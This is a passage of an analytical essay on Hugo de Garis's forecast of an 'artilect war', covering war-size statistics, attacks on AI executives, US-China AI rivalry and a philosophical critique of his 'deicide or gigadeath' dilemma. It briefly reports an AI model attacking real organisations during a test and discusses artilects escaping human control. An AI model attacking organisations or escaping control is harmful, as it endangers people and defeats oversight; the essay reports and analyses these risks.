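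Cirillo and Taleb's data don't support the rising line either. They saw no trend in how often large wars broke out over the past 500 years, and the war that killed the largest share of humanity is one of the oldest. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms, mostly in the third century, killed about 38 million people by the usual estimate, or 19% of everyone alive. The same share today would be more than 1.3 billion people. Historians' figures for such distant wars may be badly wrong, but if this one is even roughly right, a war fought without modern weapons has already killed a share of humanity that would amount to de Garis's gigadeath today.

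The political scientist Bear Braumoeller used much the same data as Clauset in *Only the Dead* (2019). The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate of a 13% chance, over the next hundred years, of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population, or at least 70 million people. He thought gigantic wars start like other wars and grow because leaders who don't want to lose keep making decisions that seem reasonable at the time. This helps de Garis's case, because it means billions could die without anyone planning it.

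All these estimates are shaky because they extend a curve well beyond the largest wars on record, and other curves fit the record about as well. Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman found in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009) that the sizes of wars are also consistent with a log-normal distribution, under which enormous wars can be much rarer. Researchers also disagree about whether wars have become less deadly since 1945. Braumoeller told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had hoped to find a decline and mostly couldn't. A review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, called Braumoeller's case for an unchanging distribution of war sizes "weak and confused", and a reanalysis of Clauset's data on a University of Oslo blog reached partly different conclusions.

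A chance of about one in ten that some war will kill a billion people by 2100 is still alarming, but it covers wars over any issue, while de Garis considers a major war over artilects almost certain. To move from 10% to 95%, he would need evidence about 170 times as likely to appear if the war were coming as if it weren't. A graph of past wars can't provide such evidence, so his forecast has to rest on what is special about the dispute over artilects.

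### Civil wars and wars between states

Such a war might be unusual in who would fight it. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) examined yearly battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars mostly become large by escalating, not by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. Each further year of a war carries a risk of about 10% that the fighting will at least double in intensity and a 1% risk that it will grow tenfold.

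Very large civil wars, however, tend to calm down, while wars between states are as likely to escalate as to subside, whatever their size. When Clauset and colleagues simulated future civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most had between 1,000 and a million battle deaths. The coup and purge in de Garis's 2008 paper would start a civil war inside a world state, and on this evidence it would probably kill far fewer than billions of people. In the draft's glossary, de Garis expects the world state to "banish major wars from the planet".

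Clauset and colleagues suggest that rebels may be able to keep escalating if they acquire the powers of a state, as the Confederacy did in the American Civil War. De Garis's asteroid colony would be an extreme case of this. A war that kills billions therefore seems to require Cosmists who control a government or have weapons as powerful as a government's.

### Climbing time

De Garis told Vice that he rejects the *Terminator* scenario of humans fighting machines, because people will become alarmed before the machines get very smart. His prediction requires a "climbing time" of more than about five years, because otherwise the two camps would not have time to reach an artilect war.

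De Garis expected machine intelligence to increase slowly because he thought brain builders would have to copy the human brain, which evolution assembled from thousands of parts. Neuroscientists would decipher one part at a time, and each discovery would make the machines slightly smarter. But he admitted that a few parts might be enough. In that case, he wrote, artilects could escape human control "in seconds", and the debate between Cosmists and Terrans would become irrelevant.

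De Garis gives a minimum climbing time for the war but no maximum. There ought to be one, because if the climb is slow enough, people could settle the dispute before they fight over it. Fifty years would be long enough to raise armies, but also to agree on rules, get used to the machines or find out how to make them safe. A successful ban would lengthen the climb, which might give people time to prevent the war or to prepare for it. In the asteroid story, the Cosmists build their colony because of the ban.

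It isn't clear whether the climb has begun, or when. If it began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the five years end in November 2027. De Garis did not expect it to start before 2030, and he thought that by then space travel would be cheap enough for the Cosmists to leave in large numbers. If machines begin improving explosively within the next year or so, his account implies that there will be no artilect war, though artilects might still kill everyone. A war late in the century now seems to require either that progress slows a great deal or that people hold it back for decades.

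### His predictions so far

De Garis's hardware forecasts have done badly. In the 2008 paper, he used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, to predict storage of one bit per atom by about 2020. The largest solid-state drives hold about $10^{15}$ bits, roughly a billion times fewer than he expected a hand-held artilect to store. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but they needed a special microscope and a temperature close to absolute zero. In the draft, he also expected tiny robots that build things atom by atom to be well developed between 2020 and 2030, but none exists as of late 2026.

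AI arrived without any of this, and without anyone deciphering the brain. Developers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, using fairly ordinary chips and little neuroscience. De Garis pictured conversational machines starting as toys with the understanding of a small child and improving gradually as household robots spread. Conversational AI in 2026 writes software and proves theorems, but robots still don't do most people's housework.

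De Garis wrote in 2001 that he didn't think machines would take off beyond human intelligence in the next fifty years or so. That period runs until about 2051, but the prediction already looks too cautious, although he was too optimistic about atomic-scale technology.

De Garis's war scenario depends on technologies that are behind the schedule he predicted. He imagined a few hundred people building artilects in hidden rooms with molecular equipment. The data centres behind the leading models of 2026 would be hard to hide, so anyone who wanted to defy a ban would probably need a government's protection.

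His predictions about people have been more accurate. The public has grown more uneasy as the machines have become more capable, and researchers warned of the dangers years before most people were interested. But he expected a serious incident to lead to a ban, and the incidents so far, such as the Claude model's attacks on real organisations during a test, have not led to one.

### Attacks on AI developers

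The violence that de Garis predicted has begun on a small scale. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that somebody tried to firebomb the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Police found a manifesto that advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. A Texas man pleaded not guilty to charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The same month, another man allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic's staff as punishment for a supposed theft.

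The motives vary. The manifesto is the clearest case of something like a Terran motive, but ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about the suspect's mental health emerged at a hearing in July. The man in the supposed theft case had a personal grievance. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a man who told the chatbot he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke, because its answers annoyed him.

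None of these incidents killed anyone. By Cirillo and Taleb's definition, even a minor armed conflict involves at least 25 battle-related deaths and a government on one side. Better signs of a coming war would be groups that trained fighters, a public that sheltered them, a government that stopped prosecuting them, or Cosmists who hit back. So far, the police have investigated and the courts have held hearings. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign against modern technology, but no army followed him. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 led to a world war, but only because the great powers already had armies and alliances prepared for one.

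More attacks are quite likely, though. Combs (2026) reported in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. The Cosmists' arguments from momentum are this kind of talk. People who believe that no law or election can stop artilects have less reason to rely on either.

De Garis also predicted Cosmist and Terran political parties, but no major party fits either description. In 2025 American investors and technology executives put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund for candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started a rival effort to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. The two sides disagree about how to regulate the AI industry, and neither campaigns to build godlike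 machines or to ban them permanently.

The dispute also cuts across existing parties. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama, both supported the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. This makes war less likely, because people who disagree about AI but agree about taxes, religion or immigration are harder to divide into two armies. That could change quickly if one large party endorsed a ban and its opponents deliberately rejected it.

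### The United States and China

A war between states would not need such a movement. In the 2008 paper, de Garis expected China to overtake the United States as the dominant power and Cosmism to become entrenched in both countries' defence departments. A general can want better weapons than the enemy's without wanting to create a god, so "Cosmism" is the wrong word for this. But the rivalry is real, and both countries have nuclear weapons. According to the Mershon Center, Braumoeller found that international orders, such as the Western liberal one, mostly keep the peace among their members but make war with rival orders more likely.

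Competition over AI could lead to such a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would probably sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, beginning with cyberattacks and possibly going as far as strikes on data centres. They thought the threat of sabotage might deter both sides from racing ahead. It might also lead to the escalation that Braumoeller feared, particularly if each government believed that the other was months from an unbeatable advantage. For reasons that had little to do with AI, the United States and China might also go to war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

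These routes to billions of deaths are more plausible than an asteroid colony, but they don't lead to an artilect war in de Garis's sense, because both governments would be trying to build the most powerful machines and neither would be fighting to keep humans dominant. His forecast would come closer to the truth if a group of states banned superintelligence and one refused to comply. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If the data centre belonged to a nuclear power, the attack could start a war over whether to build artilects.

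Washington and Beijing could avoid most of these wars without agreeing on whether anyone should ever build an artilect, but each would need good evidence that the other was not about to build one first.

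## Whether the dilemma is coherently posed

In the 2001 draft, de Garis calls the choice over artilects a "horrific moral dilemma", but he doesn't set it out step by step. His introductory chapter suggests an argument like this:

1. Humanity must either build artilects or refuse to build them.
2. If humanity builds them, it accepts the risk that they will exterminate the human species.
3. Accepting that risk is monstrous.
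4. If humanity refuses to build them, it commits deicide.
5. Deicide is monstrous.
6. So humanity will do something monstrous whatever it chooses.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but de Garis doesn't assert all of them himself. He has the Terrans say that accepting the risk is monstrous, and the Cosmists say that deicide is. His own claims imply only that somebody will call humanity monstrous whatever it does, and many political decisions are like that. A country that permits abortion allows what some of its citizens consider murder, and a country that bans it violates what others consider a basic right. This doesn't show that every country must do something monstrous, because one group of citizens may be wrong.

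The stronger conclusion follows only for someone who accepts both accusations. A consistent Terran sees nothing wrong with refusing to build artilects, and a consistent Cosmist sees nothing wrong with building them, so the argument applies only to people who are torn, as de Garis is.

### What philosophers mean by a dilemma

Philosophers usually require more than a difficult decision before they call something a "moral dilemma." According to Terrance McConnell's *Moral Dilemmas* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person must be required to do each of two things and able to do either but not both, and neither requirement may override the other. Plato described a man who borrows a weapon from a friend who then goes out of his mind. The man ought to return the weapon and ought to protect people from harm, but protecting people plainly matters more, so his conflict of duties is not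 a dilemma.

The standard example of a genuine dilemma comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she doesn't choose. She has the same reason to save each child, so neither reason can override the other.

De Garis's terms "speciecide" and "deicide" both describe killing, which makes his dilemma look like Sophie's choice between two victims. But if an artilect that never exists is not a victim, the reasons for building artilects and for refusing to are different in kind, and one may well override the other.

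McConnell describes another way a dilemma could arise, from the philosopher Lisa Tessman. She thinks some moral requirements are non-negotiable because violating them imposes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. If two such requirements conflict, a person will do wrong either way. Exposing billions of people to death without their consent could well violate such a requirement. Refusing to build an artilect doesn't seem to, since nobody would suffer the loss.

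### Required and forbidden at once

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can face a genuine moral dilemma at all. Write $OA$ for "this person ought to do $A$". If Sophie ought to save her son and ought to save her daughter, it seems to follow that she ought to save both:

$$(OA \wedge OB) \rightarrow O(A \wedge B)$$

Philosophers call this rule "agglomeration". But Sophie can't save both, and on a common view nobody has a duty to do the impossible. So she both has and doesn't have a duty to save both, which is a contradiction.

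In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams accepted that there are moral dilemmas but rejected agglomeration, the rule that if someone ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. He observed that Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both, and he thought "ought" could work similarly. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen defends Williams's account of moral conflict but finds this solution too crude. Beirlaen's own version of the rule depends on the principle that people can do whatever they ought to do.

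Neither solution is enough to rescue de Garis, because his two options are building and not building. If refusing to build is forbidden, building is required, so on his account building is both required and forbidden. This contradicts a more basic principle:

$$OA \rightarrow \neg O\neg A$$

McConnell notes that even most philosophers who believe in dilemmas accept the principle that nothing is both required and forbidden. Sophie's case contradicts this principle only if one infers, from the fact that she can't save both children, that a duty to save her son is a duty not to save her daughter. A defender of dilemmas can reject that inference, but de Garis's argument doesn't use it.

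Stated more carefully, the Cosmist duty is to bring higher beings into existence, and the Terran duty is to protect the people who already exist. These duties require different actions, which conflict only if artilects are dangerous. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a set of rules is consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. People could carry out both duties in a world where artilects were certain to be harmless.

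That does not help anyone in a world where the duties do conflict. But Marcus also argued that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that their duties conflict as rarely as possible. Someone who felt both duties would therefore have a good reason to find out how to make artilects harmless before building any.

### Risk and disagreement

A person can be unsure what to do without being in a dilemma, because they don't know which duty is stronger. A good test is to suppose that they knew all the facts. Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill begin the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* by observing that many famous cases in ethics assume such knowledge. If Abe diverts a runaway trolley, one person will certainly die, and if he doesn't, five certainly will.

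If humanity knew that artilects would always be kind to people, the Terrans might still find them creepy, but they would lose their main reason to forbid them. If humanity knew that artilects would kill everyone, nearly everyone who is now undecided would oppose building them. For most people, the choice is hard because they don't know how artilects would behave, and better evidence would make it easier. De Garis is an exception. He remains torn even when he imagines being certain that billions will die, so his conflict is at least partly between values.

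Most of the conflict de Garis forecasts is instead a disagreement between people. A Terran thinks nobody may build artilects and a Cosmist thinks somebody must, but neither feels required to do two incompatible things. Their situation would trouble a moral theorist more if a single theory gave them incompatible duties. A theory on which everyone ought to follow their own conscience would do this, because it would require the Cosmist to build the artilect and the Terran to stop him. Each would still know what to do, and the result could be the war de Garis predicts.

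### Outcomes that don't line up

The phrase "deicide or gigadeath" suggests that humanity can avoid either evil by accepting the other. The possible outcomes don't divide so neatly:

| Outcome | If humanity builds | If humanity refuses |
|---|---|---|
| War among humans | Possible, if Terrans attack the builders | Possible, if Cosmists resist the ban |
| Extermination by artilects | Possible | Only if the ban fails |
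| War, then extermination | Possible | Only if the ban fails |
| Neither | Possible | Possible |

A war among humans can happen whether artilects are built or banned, because somebody has to enforce a ban and the Cosmists may fight back. So gigadeath can't simply be a consequence of building artilects.

The war gives humanity a reason not to build only to the extent that building makes it more likely. Suppose it would kill $D$ people and has a probability of $w_b$ if humanity builds and $w_r$ if humanity refuses. The number of expected deaths that count against building is then

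$$(w_b - w_r) \times D$$

De Garis considers a major war almost certain. If its probability is 95% whether or not humanity builds godlike machines, the expected deaths are the same either way and have no bearing on the choice. If building them raised the probability from 90% to 95% and the war killed five billion people, building would add 250 million expected deaths. But refusing to build them could just as easily raise the probability. In de Garis's asteroid story, the Cosmists leave to escape a ban, and the war begins when the Terrans find them.

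### Responsibility for other people's violence

Even if building artilects made war more likely, the builders wouldn't be the only people responsible for the dead, since the war would also require many other people to decide to fight. In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that a person's act doesn't make them responsible for a harm if someone else, who knows what they are doing, then causes it deliberately or recklessly. He gave the example of Martin Luther King, whose critics blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed his marches. Gewirth thought King's opponents were responsible.

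On this principle, Terrans who attacked the builders would be responsible for the people they killed, and so would Cosmists who fired back at cities. But unlike King's marchers, who endangered no one, people who built an artilect might be endangering everybody. If a man juggles dynamite on a crowded train and a passenger injures a bystander while trying to take it from him, the juggler deserves most of the blame.

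The builders' blame for a war would depend on how dangerous their work was and whether the Terrans could have stopped it by gentler means. Using the war dead to answer these questions would be circular, because how the deaths should count depends on the answers.

Gewirth's principle also has an implausible consequence for the other kind of gigadeath, in which an artilect chooses to exterminate humanity. The artilect would be an intelligent being acting deliberately, so its builders would apparently be innocent. But an official who releases a prisoner, knowing that the prisoner is quite likely to kill again, shares the responsibility if he does. Another's decision can reduce a person's responsibility without removing it, particularly if that person knew what might happen and the victims had no say.

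It also matters who uses the war as an argument. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992), the philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed a similar argument, that parents should pay a kidnapper because children should be with their parents and he won't return their child unless they pay. This is reasonable advice from a friend of the family, but outrageous from the kidnapper, who could give the child back. In the same way, a neutral observer can warn scientists that their work may lead to a war. A Terran who says "Don't build it, or we will start a war that kills billions" is making a threat, and so is a Cosmist who says the same about a ban.

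The scientists should still take the warning seriously, because deaths that other people would cause can be a strong reason for caution even when the scientists would bear little blame for them. Similarly, a newspaper editor may have every right to print a true story that will enrage a minister's supporters, and still hold it for a day so that the police can prepare.

De Garis tends to equate how many people would die with how much he would be to blame. He asks whether a war over artilects would make him a worse monster than Hitler or Stalin, apparently because it would kill more people. But Hitler and Stalin deliberately had people killed, while de Garis would have helped start a conflict in which others did the killing. He might deserve serious criticism for that, especially as he expected it, but the number of deaths doesn't measure how much criticism he deserves.

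### Whether "humanity" can choose

The argument also treats humanity as one agent choosing between two options, but de Garis predicts that humanity will not act as one. In the 2001 draft, he compares the conflict he foresees to a "planetary civil war", and he expects governments to protect their weapons laboratories even if a Terran majority is screaming for the laboratories' closure.

This matters because, according to McConnell, a group such as a business or a nation can have duties only if it has, or ought to have, a central standpoint from which to make decisions. Billions of people don't form such a group just by living on the same planet and disagreeing about the same question.

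A majority vote wouldn't necessarily make humanity's position coherent. Suppose 40% of people are Terrans who think only building is monstrous, 40% are Cosmists who think only refusing is monstrous, and the remaining 20% think both are. Then 60% of humanity believes building is monstrous, and 60% believes refusing is. If humanity's opinion is whatever most people think, humanity faces a dilemma between two monstrous options, even though 80% of people think only one of them is monstrous.

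De Garis expects a world government by about mid-century, and as early as 1989 he thought artilects alone were a strong reason to create one. Such a government could decide on humanity's behalf, but its duties might still differ from those of the people it governed. McConnell reports a case by the philosopher Alexander Dietz in which a group ought to save two strangers and needs every member's help to do so, but one member ought to be saving her own child at the same time. If humanity as a whole had a duty to build artilects, nearly every parent would be in that woman's position.

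Replacing "humanity" with particular people also changes what refusal means. A scientist who refuses to build an artilect only has to find other work, and her refusal kills nobody. A government that refuses on everyone's behalf has to use inspectors, and perhaps soldiers, to stop the scientists who disagree. De Garis's "deicide" describes the scientist's refusal at least as well as the government's, but his war can arise only from attempts to stop other people from building artilects.

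### A sure loss against a gamble

De Garis treats building artilects as a risk that they will wipe us out, but not building them as a certain loss, which he calls "deicide", even though both choices involve uncertainty.

Artilects might never work, or they might suffer or feel nothing. So even if creating a happy god would be wonderful, people who refuse to build artilects give up only a chance of creating one. Their refusal also may not be final, because somebody could build artilects later.

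This difference in wording can influence people's choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two ways of fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the safe programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would certainly die, only 22% chose it. People were much more willing to gamble when the certain outcome was described as a loss. Calling refusal "deicide" could have the same effect, which might help explain why so many people in de Garis's audiences voted to build.

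### If artilects are inevitable

A dilemma also requires that a person can choose either option, and de Garis sometimes suggests that humanity can't refuse to build artilects. At the end of his war scenario in the 2001 draft, he describes "a kind of cosmic inevitability about the rise of the artilect" and says that humanity may not be able to stop it. He speculates that the artilect's rise may even be inherent in the laws of physics. If humanity can't stop it, refusing isn't an option, and nobody could have a duty to prevent artilects.

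In the 2008 paper, de Garis makes the milder claim that building artilects will be "inevitable, because we will choose to do it". A choice can be inevitable in the sense that it is practically certain. For example, it is practically certain that a loving mother won't sell her baby, but she is able to, and not selling it is still her choice. If artilects are inevitable only in this sense, humanity will build them although it could have refused, and it still makes sense to argue about whether building them is morally right.

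The milder claim applies better to individuals than to humanity. Any scientist may be able to refuse to build artilects, but she cannot make all the others refuse, now and in every later generation. For her, artilects may therefore be inevitable, even though her own part in building them is not.

De Garis says he feels that in one sense he has chosen to build brains, and in another he has no choice, because the Cosmist case is so compelling. But being persuaded by an argument is different from being unable to resist it. If the Cosmist case left him no alternative, he ought to stop being torn and build with a clear conscience.

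If humanity could only postpone artilects, it would still have to make important decisions about who should build them, when, and with what precautions. A Terran war would be even harder to justify, because billions of people would die for a delay. De Garis seems to accept that a war would only delay artilects, since he expects the Cosmists to win in the end.

### A version that holds together

It is possible to repair these faults without losing what troubles de Garis. The argument should concern someone who can really make the decision, such as a government that could permit or stop a particular project. It should also treat both options as uncertain, and leave out the word "deicide" and the assumption that only building leads to war:

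1. A government must decide whether to let a project build artilects now.
2. The project has some chance of creating beings whose existence would be enormously valuable, though not for anyone alive today.
3. It also has some chance of killing everyone alive today, most of whom haven't agreed to the risk.
4. Stopping the project would reduce both chances.
5. Thoughtful people disagree about how to weigh that kind of value against the lives of existing people, and nobody has a method that all of them accept.
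6. So whatever the government decides, it will be unable to justify its decision to all of them.

This argument is coherent, and its premises are plausible to anyone who thinks that artilects are possible and could have lives worth living. But its conclusion, that the government can't satisfy everyone, is much weaker than de Garis's and leaves open whether the government can do the right thing.

Someone might try to restore the dilemma by claiming that the options can't be compared, even in principle. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). If two options are exactly equal in value, a slight improvement to one should make it the better option. Suppose a person is torn about an artilect project with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and engineers then reduce the chance to 9.9%. The person will probably be just as torn as before. If so, they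 didn't think the options were exactly equal. They may think the options can't be compared, or they may be unsure which is better.

Even if the options can't be compared, it doesn't follow that both are wrong. A student who can't say whether a life in music would be better or worse than a life in medicine may choose either. When one option endangers other people, however, the lack of a comparison weakens the case for that option more. A government that lets the project go ahead has to tell those people why the artilect's possible value justifies the risk to their lives, which it can't do if nobody can compare the two. If it stops the project, it owes the scientists an explanation for the loss of their work, but it doesn't owe one to an artilect.

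### Deciding under moral uncertainty

Someone torn in this way is unsure which moral theory is right. Over the past few decades, philosophers have proposed several ways to make decisions under such uncertainty.

The simplest method is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true. De Garis roughly did this when he decided that he was more Cosmist than Terran. But this method ignores how much is at stake, so someone who was 51% Cosmist and 49% Terran would risk everyone's life on a difference of two percentage points.

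Another method is to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind of uncertainty and choose the option with the highest average value. If a person gives theory $i$ a probability of $p_i$, and that theory gives an option a value of $v_i$, the option's expected value is

$$\sum_i p_i v_i$$

This takes the stakes into account, perhaps too much. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) discusses the problem that a very improbable theory can dominate the decision if it assigns large enough values, as Cosmism does to an artilect.

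The values also have to be on the same scale, and it is unclear what would put them there. Suppose a Cosmist theory gives building a value of 10, a Terran theory gives it −10, and both give refusing zero. Someone who is only 1% Cosmist gets an expected value of

$$0.01 \times 10 - 0.99 \times 10 = -9.8$$

and should refuse. Multiplying every number in the Cosmist theory by 1,000 leaves all its advice the same, because only the proportions between its values affect that advice. But the expected value of building is then 90.1, and the same person should build. Neither theory contains anything that tells us which scale to use. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, responds to philosophers who hoped that moral uncertainty would yield robust lessons despite widespread moral disagreement. He thinks that they drew their conclusions too simply, partly because people can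 reasonably compare theories in different ways.

One could put every theory on the same scale by scoring its best option 1 and its worst 0. The Cosmists then couldn't win just by assigning an enormous value to building. But if building and refusing are the only options, the more probable theory always wins. This is equivalent to the earlier method, in which a difference of two percentage points in probability was enough to justify risking everyone's life.

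The result changes if there is a third option, such as waiting. Suppose that under the Cosmist theory building now is worth 1 and never building is worth 0, that under the Terran theory these values are reversed, and that a long wait is worth 0.9 under both. For someone who gives the Cosmist theory probability $p$, the expected value is $p$ for building now, $1-p$ for never building, and 0.9 for waiting. Waiting is best unless they are more than 90% sure of one theory. If a wait is worth only 0.2 to strict Terrans, because it might end with artilects, waiting is best only when $p$ is between about 47% and 67%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much an undecided person can lose by treating the choice as binary.

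All these methods are for people who have doubts. They might well help de Garis or the people who told him they shared his conflict. A Terran who is certain that nobody may risk human extinction has no moral uncertainty to resolve, and neither does a fanatical Cosmist. Together in a parliament, they would still be two people who disagree, not one mind with evenly divided beliefs, and finding a fair way to settle their disagreement is a political problem.

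### Guilt either way

De Garis says he feels partly responsible for the suffering he expects his methods to cause, yet he also feels it would be a tragedy to stop. Some philosophers think feelings like these can reveal a genuine dilemma. Nair (2015) summarizes the argument in *Moral dilemmas*: guilt is appropriate only if a person ought to have acted differently, and in some hard cases guilt is appropriate whatever the person does, so in those cases they ought to have acted differently whatever they did.

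The usual objection is that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will feel awful about the pain, but she has done nothing wrong and needn't think she has. She feels regret, which can be as intense as guilt but doesn't include the belief that one has done wrong. So we have to know that both options are wrong before we can say that guilt is appropriate either way.

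People can also feel guilty without having done anything wrong. McConnell describes Bill, who is driving carefully when a seven-year-old boy on a sled slides under his car and dies. Bill couldn't have seen him coming, but he feels terrible guilt, and we would think less of him if he calmly remarked that it wasn't his fault. De Garis's guilt is even further removed from wrongdoing, since it is about a war that may never happen. He complains that too many of the physicists who built nuclear weapons had qualms only after the bombs fell. His own qualms may be admirable for coming so early, but they aren't evidence that he has already done wrong.

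De Garis also feels differently about the two options. When he imagines the war, he talks about responsibility and guilt, and wonders whether he is a monster. He usually talks about a world without artilects as a tragedy, which one can be sad about without blaming anybody. The argument from guilt requires that he would also feel guilty if he stopped his work, and he gives little sign of that.

Even regret for the unbuilt artilects would need some explanation. Williams thought that when a person acts on the stronger of two obligations, the weaker one doesn't vanish, and they may rightly regret not having fulfilled it. Fives (2024) replies that this requires a further argument for why anyone should regret not acting on an outweighed reason. That argument is easy to make when someone breaks a small promise to a friend in order to help a stranger in trouble, because the friend is still waiting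 and deserves an apology. If humanity decides not to build artilects, there is nobody to apologize to. A Cosmist could still be sorry that the universe lacks something magnificent, much as people are sorry that Mozart died at 35, but that feeling doesn't imply that anyone did wrong.

If humanity builds artilects and they kill everyone, no one will be left to feel guilty. Because that would be the worst outcome, the guilt people would feel afterwards is a poor guide to which option is wrong.
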